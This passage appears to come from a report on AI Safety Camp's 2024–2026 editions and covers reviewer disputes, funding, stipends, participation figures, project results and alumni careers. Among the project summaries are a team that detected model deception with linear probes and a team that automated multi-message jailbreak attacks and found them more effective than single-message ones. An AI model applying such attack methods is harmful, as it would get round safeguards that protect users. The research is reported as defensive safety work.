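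On project quality, Linsefors replied that she would have accepted every project Ellen accepted, and that the organisers have little involvement once a project starts. Ellen's role outside his own area was only logistical, and that area held about one in seven projects, so his judgement as a reviewer can't have directly affected most of the camp. Linsefors was not neutral, since she had a low threshold for accepting projects herself and was defending a friend and colleague. But Habryka didn't name any project that Ellen should have rejected, and the opinions he passed on were private, so nobody else could check them.

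Bushnaq was not convinced by Ellen's technical arguments, which makes his support more informative. He said Habryka's report gave him "serious pause" and details might change his decision to donate. But he felt close to the camps and hadn't heard such complaints. Ellen had held the same views during AISC6, which Bushnaq had found excellent.

The claim about deterrence is harder to assess. Linsefors said she would be surprised if the effect was significant, and applications to join AISC10 teams rose 65% from the year before, so Ellen was probably not driving away a large share of potential participants. But the total could have risen even if a few experienced researchers stayed away, and Habryka was more likely to know them. They might also have made good leads, but the camp published no figures on how many people applied to lead a project.

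A related worry was that weak projects would make strong researchers reluctant to lead their own projects at the same camp. Linsefors replied that AISC wasn't trying to attract high-profile leads, who can find collaborators elsewhere. She wanted to start worthwhile projects that wouldn't otherwise happen.

### A new experience rule for AISC11

Until AISC10, the organisers asked all prospective project leads for research experience, whatever the project. Someone a year into a physics PhD met the stated requirement for leading a protest campaign, while an experienced union organiser would have qualified only if other experience counted.

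In the AISC11 call, AI Safety Camp kept the old requirement for research projects and wrote a separate one for projects to stop harmful AI. The leads of these stop-AI projects, now called project leads, must have overseen work in the project's area or send a solid plan to recruit and rely on teammates who have. For example, someone who wants to organise tech workers to gain bargaining power needs experience of doing that. Ellen had already set much the same condition for Williams's AISC9 project.

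## Funding, participation and results

Linsefors and Ellen vetted the AISC9 proposals as volunteers because they had frozen most of the camp's money. Some of it had come from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, and FTX's creditors might demand it back. AI Safety Camp told donors that it had set aside $255,000 for such claims. In June 2023 this meant freezing a year of salary for three staff, and the operations coordinator had to leave. The other two still had $99,000 from SFF, but it was earmarked for stipends (fixed payments to participants).

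In December 2023 the organisers asked for donations on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects publicly and get their money back if a campaign misses its minimum. A budget version of AISC10 would cost $58,000, covering $2,000 for software and four months' pay for two organisers at $7,000 a month each. In this version, the organisers would get the teams started and then leave them alone. A normal version would cost $313,000, including six months' pay for three organisers and $185,000 in stipends.

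The campaign's minimum was $28,000, enough to pay two people for two months. Five donors had offered $7,000 on Manifund by 24 January 2024, when Linsefors and Ellen published *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*. The organisers needed another $21,000 to keep that money, and they wrote that they had no savings left for another unpaid edition. Linsefors commented that if they raised only the minimum, they would try to run something like a camp and she would probably quit afterwards.

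They reached their funding goal after Manifund extended the deadline by two weeks. Some time after AISC9 ended, Ellen announced that they had found funds for back pay and for AISC10 salaries. They also had some money for stipends and for a trial organiser to help with the growing number of proposals. Kralisch seems to have taken that job. Ellen didn't name the source of the money.

AI Safety Camp listed its income for AISC10 in its appeal for AISC11, and Ellen posted the spending after the camp.

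| AISC10 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Donations on Manifund | $65,500 |
| Other private donors | $7,500 |
| SFF speculation grantors | $30,000 |
| **Reported income** | **$103,000** |
| Salaries for three organisers | $110,000 |
| Stipends | $76,000 |
| Team reimbursements | $2,000 |
| Software | $1,000 |
| **Reported spending** | **$189,000** |

The camp spent $86,000 more than its listed income. The money Ellen announced for back pay and salaries may account for the difference, as may reserves, since the organisers expected to have at least $21,000 left from past camps. The $110,000 may include back pay for AISC9, in which case AISC10 itself cost less than $189,000.

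Organisers' salaries came close to the $126,000 in the normal budget, while participants' stipends came to about 40% of what that budget allowed. Most of the shortfall therefore fell on participants, and the organisers largely stopped working unpaid.

### Who received stipends

AISC9 had the $99,000 from SFF, which would not have covered stipends for everyone at the rates AI Safety Camp budgeted for the following year ($1,500 per lead and $1,000 per team member). By the end of the camp, Linsefors reported that the stipend money was gone or nearly gone.

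For AISC10, the organisers offered stipends only to people who said the money would help their work, giving priority to research leads (up to $36,000), then to team members in low-income countries (up to $28,000). Stipends for everyone else would have required up to $78,000, which the camp didn't have. AI Safety Camp described AISC10 stipends on its older fundraising page as restricted to low-income countries, but Ellen's accounts show that leads were paid too. One lead, Chris Leong, wrote that the stipend had reduced his financial stress and let him concentrate on the project.

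AI Safety Camp argued that stipends make people more committed and free them from side jobs. A commenter on Remmelt Ellen's appeal for AISC11 suspected that stipends accounted for over 80% of the costs and under 20% of the benefit. Linsefors calculated that they were 76% of the fully funded budget and basically agreed about the benefit. She called them the camp's least cost-effective expense, though she thought stipends for participants from low-income countries were probably worth paying. For everyone else, she would rather save the money for future camps.

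### Why grantmakers held back

Few funders gave their reasons publicly. The evaluator who had assessed the camp for both SFF and LTFF was too busy to do so again for AISC9, but sent the organisers a guess, saying he was "not currently super interested" in most of the projects they had found leads for, or in the area for restricting AI. Ellen later quoted this reply to Habryka, saying it was all he had been able to tell donors about Habryka's views. The evaluator was therefore apparently Habryka, which would make the guess and his later criticism of the camp one person's opinion.

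For AISC10, the camp got $30,000 from SFF's speculation grantors, who can award money ahead of the main round, but no main grant. It received two pieces of feedback, neither of which criticized the camp. One was from "a big believer in this project", and the other was a general explanation that SFF had about 100 projects to consider and that money was tighter since Open Philanthropy, a much larger grantmaker, had stopped funding the rationalist community.

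Whatever individual evaluators thought of the uncontrollability argument, SFF had also given $305,000 to the research on it that Ellen works on. The camp counts that research as an AISC7 project. The grant was about three times AISC10's listed income.

In their first appeal, the organisers guessed that they lacked funding because there were too few funders and they had spent little time networking and explaining their views. Ellen thought Open Philanthropy's programmes didn't suit a camp that has no university behind it and doesn't select for "highly talented" young people. He also suspected that his public criticism of Open Philanthropy for supporting AGI companies had not helped. But the camp had mostly not applied to Open Philanthropy, which turned down its brief request in early 2023 to replace the FTX money. Linsefors said that past experiences had left her unwilling to write grant applications,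 so Ellen had to write them.

Austin Chen, who had approved the AISC10 campaign on Manifund's behalf, made a small donation to AISC11 and explained why he wasn't giving more. He had no inside knowledge of the camp's quality and was confused about why other donors weren't excited. He disliked the polarisation he associated with stopping or pausing AI, and said that if he had to choose a side he might well decide that "AGI sooner would be good". Linsefors's departure also made him hesitate. He stressed that he held none of these views strongly.

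Ellen replied that the funding confused the organisers too. He considered AISC3 and AISC4 the worst editions, yet in the following year the camp received $85,000 from LTFF and $35,000 from another funder. He said the camp hosted about five times as many other projects as projects on stopping AI, and argued that slowing down gives alignment researchers more time. He said a different reason for donors to hesitate was that some alumni had gone to work at OpenAI and DeepMind.

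His point about the number of projects would reassure a donor who could fund only the technical ones. A commenter on AI Safety Camp's appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed letting donors do this. Ellen answered that more than half of the organisers' time goes into communication and logistics for everyone, and that separate fundraising can cause internal conflict. He was not entirely against earmarking stipends, but thought it would take a lot of administration. A year earlier, the organisers had told donors they could earmark their money for whatever they wanted, and Linsefors was still inviting donors to ask about this in January 2025. Ellen and Linsefors might therefore have given different answers to a donor with Chen's reservations.

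### Whether the finances steadied

AISC11 also began with a funding emergency. In January 2025, with AISC10 just under way, the organisers asked for $15,000 to support ten projects informally, $40,000 for a camp of 25 projects, $70,000 to add a third organiser, or $300,000 to pay stipends as well. At one point they had about $6,000, and the campaign would have failed if it had not reached $15,000 by 1 February.

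AISC11 ran from January to April 2026 with 27 projects, according to Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (AISC11)*. This is close to what the organisers had promised for $40,000.

For AISC12, AI Safety Camp asked for $126,000 to cover salaries and project support, and up to $180,000 to plan further ahead and look for another organiser. SFF agreed to match donations until 31 March 2026. AI Safety Camp first advertised $90,000 of matching money and later said $50,000 was left, so donors had probably used $40,000 of it in between. The appeal mentions up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing, but no stipends.

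The organisers had SFF's support and asked for realistic salaries from the start, both improvements on 2024. But they were still raising money one camp at a time, and the longer runway Ellen had wanted was only in the optional second tier.

### How many people took part

| | AISC9 | AISC10 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications to join a team | 222 | 405 or 420 |
| Projects advertised | 29 | 32 |
| Projects under way (AISC9) or in the final record (AISC10) | 26 | 27 |
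| Team members accepted | 130 | 192 |
| Share of applicants accepted | 59% | 46–47% |

Linsefors and Ellen counted 130 participants in AISC9 in January 2024, but Linsefors gave the total as 159 when the camp ended. The larger number probably includes the research leads, since an impact assessment of the camp describes the 130 as participants other than leads, and the difference of 29 equals the number of projects advertised. Only 26 projects were under way in January, but some had more than one lead, so there could still have been 29 leads.

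The difference between the two figures for AISC10 applications is harder to explain, though Linsefors may have included late applications in the 420 she gave in *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp*. Her count of 192 acceptances excludes leads, so it is comparable with the 130 in AISC9.

AI Safety Camp said that applications rose 65% and projects 19% from AISC9 to AISC10. Compared with its published AISC9 figures, however, applications rose 82%, from 222 to 405, and projects rose 10%, from 29 to 32. The camp's percentages imply about 245 applications and 27 projects for AISC9, so the organisers may have used later counts.

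Applications jumped after staying between 219 and 229 for three years, a period when the organisers had worried that newer programmes would take their applicants. Most of the growth went into larger teams, which averaged five members in AISC9 and at least six in AISC10. Team sizes varied a lot. One AISC10 interpretability project lists 23 people in its final summary, and the Stop AI campaign lists two.

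### What the teams produced

Linsefors named three AISC9 projects as examples of good results. Domenic Rosati's team worked on representation noising, which makes a model's internal representations of harmful material closer to noise, so that anyone retraining the model to be harmful has less to recover. Alice Rigg's team studied bilinear networks, in which each layer multiplies pairs of inputs and adds up the results. This structure makes it easier to work out what a layer does from its weights alone. Jobst Heitzig's project, SatisfIA, was about agents with target ranges.

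The data disclosure project came closest to affecting policy. Marcel Mir Teijeiro, a recent law graduate, joined a team that was developing a simple technical way to meet the EU AI Act's transparency requirement for training data. According to his comment on the AISC11 fundraising page, the team submitted its proposal to an EU AI Office consultation, and artists' organisations took an interest. He was still in touch with people drafting the Act's code of practice. The project also received $10,000 from SFF's speculation grantors. It seems to have grown out of Ellen's project with lawyers, whose plans included disclosure rules under the Act, so Ellen's area produced one of the edition's more tangible results.

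Another AISC9 project helped run a four-day online conference in May 2024, according to Horizon Omega's *Virtual AI Safety Unconference 2024 retrospective*. LTFF gave that project $10,000, although Habryka had recommended against funding the camp itself a year earlier.

For AISC10, AI Safety Camp published a summary of each project, usually written by the team. Benjamin Kolb led the project on soft optimisation. The usual method rewards the system for a high score and penalises it for departing from a reference policy, a way of behaving that people already consider acceptable. The team compared this with quantilisation, in which the system ranks the actions the reference policy might take and picks at random from, say, the best 10%. With that cutoff, no action can become more than ten times as likely as under the reference policy, so a rare and disastrous action stays fairly rare even if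 it scores well. Quantilisation did better in both of the team's test settings, one with a language model and one without. The team had difficulty finding suitable settings, and two are not enough to show that quantilisation works better in general.

Another team, led by Shivam Raval, tried to detect deception with linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. The probes were competitive with asking a language model to judge the text. The team submitted its work to a workshop about six weeks after the camp started, and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reached a similar result at the same time. Diogo Cruz's team automated attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages and found them consistently more effective than single-message attacks.

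The stop/pause teams are harder to assess. Mir Teijeiro's team worked on a course on legal gaps, which also includes a proposal for who should be liable. The two-person Stop AI team reported talking to thousands of people while handing out flyers. They also made short videos and gave presentations, but their summary doesn't include viewing figures to compare with the planned million people a week, or any information on whether people joined the movement. The PauseAI growth project's summary is one sentence long.

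Some work continued from one edition to the next. Rigg led a second interpretability project in AISC10. It found that a small model often writes code without planning ahead, even on tasks where others had reported planning. The final record does not include Rosati's follow-up. One AISC9 interpretability project continued in SPAR.

Very little of the camp's work has appeared in published papers. In January 2024, Thomas Kwa pointed out that only two of the papers on the camp's fundraising page were from 2022 or later, and that neither had appeared at a top conference. Ellen replied that the organisers don't aim for prestigious publications, and Bushnaq noted that the list had always been short. A year later, the list had gained one paper, on representation noising.

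Grants to former projects are also very uneven. The total rose from $613,000 to about $1.4 million between the AISC10 and AISC11 appeals, but one AISC8 policy project accounts for $584,000 of the increase. The AISC9 projects had received $20,000.

### Whether the camp starts careers

The organisers care more about what participants learn than about what they produce in three months, so alumni careers are a better test of the camp than project output. By January 2025, AI Safety Camp had counted 43 jobs in AI safety among its alumni, but many of those alumni might have found such jobs without the camp.

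The organisers paid Arb Research, a consultancy, $10,000 to estimate how many participants' careers the camp had changed. Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, looked up 101 participants from AISC4 to AISC6. Of these, 21 had published on AI or AI safety only after the camp, not counting their camp project. After excluding those who already had relevant research experience, they found eight people, or 7.9%, whose careers the camp had plausibly changed. They also surveyed alumni, and four of the 24 who answered said the camp had been pivotal. If it was pivotal for nobody else, that is 1.6% of all alumni.

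Holton and Yagudin estimated that 5–10% of participants become new researchers. They assumed 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000, which gives a cost of $6,000 to $60,000 per new researcher. The organisers quoted donors the middle of this range, $12,000 to $30,000. For comparison, LTFF was paying about $53,000 a year for someone to train as a researcher.

Applying the same 5–10% rate to AISC10's actual spending and 192 team members gives a cost of roughly $10,000 to $20,000 per researcher. At 1.6%, the cost is about $62,000. Nobody has measured the rate for the current format, so the camp could be either very cheap or rather ordinary in cost. These figures leave out the participants' time, which would come to almost 29,000 hours, most of it unpaid, if all 192 had put in ten hours a week.

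Several commenters objected to the estimate. Jan Kulveit thought the editions differed too much in format, leadership and participants to be evaluated together. Holton replied that this was why he relied on AISC4 to AISC6, which were all online, and said he wanted to repeat the analysis for the newer format. Kwa, who objected to counting newcomers at all, also pointed out that the camp had commissioned the assessment. Two of Arb's directors were alumni of the camp, and the assessment presents one of them, Gavin Leech, as a typical researcher the camp produced. Holton, who had no such connection, led the investigation, but the organisers and both directors could comment before publication.

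Ryan Kidd, replying for MATS, argued that programmes like his mostly speed up people who would have entered the field anyway. He also noted that some researchers attended both AISC and MATS, which makes it hard to tell which programme deserves the credit. But he thought the assessment missed the camp's value in teaching people to lead research, because the field is short of people who can do this and several MATS alumni said AISC had helped them learn. This benefit matters more for AISC9 and AISC10, which each had around 30 leads, than for the camps Arb studied.

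Linsefors expected a second Arb report to cover some of this by interviewing the most successful alumni and questioning people who had attended several programmes, but the report doesn't seem to have been published. For the two later editions there are only individual accounts. For example, Tristan Williams reported that two members of his AISC9 team went from being interested in AI safety to focusing on it. Mir Teijeiro, who was about to start a job at the Center for Democracy and Technology in Brussels, called the camp his "gate into AI governance".
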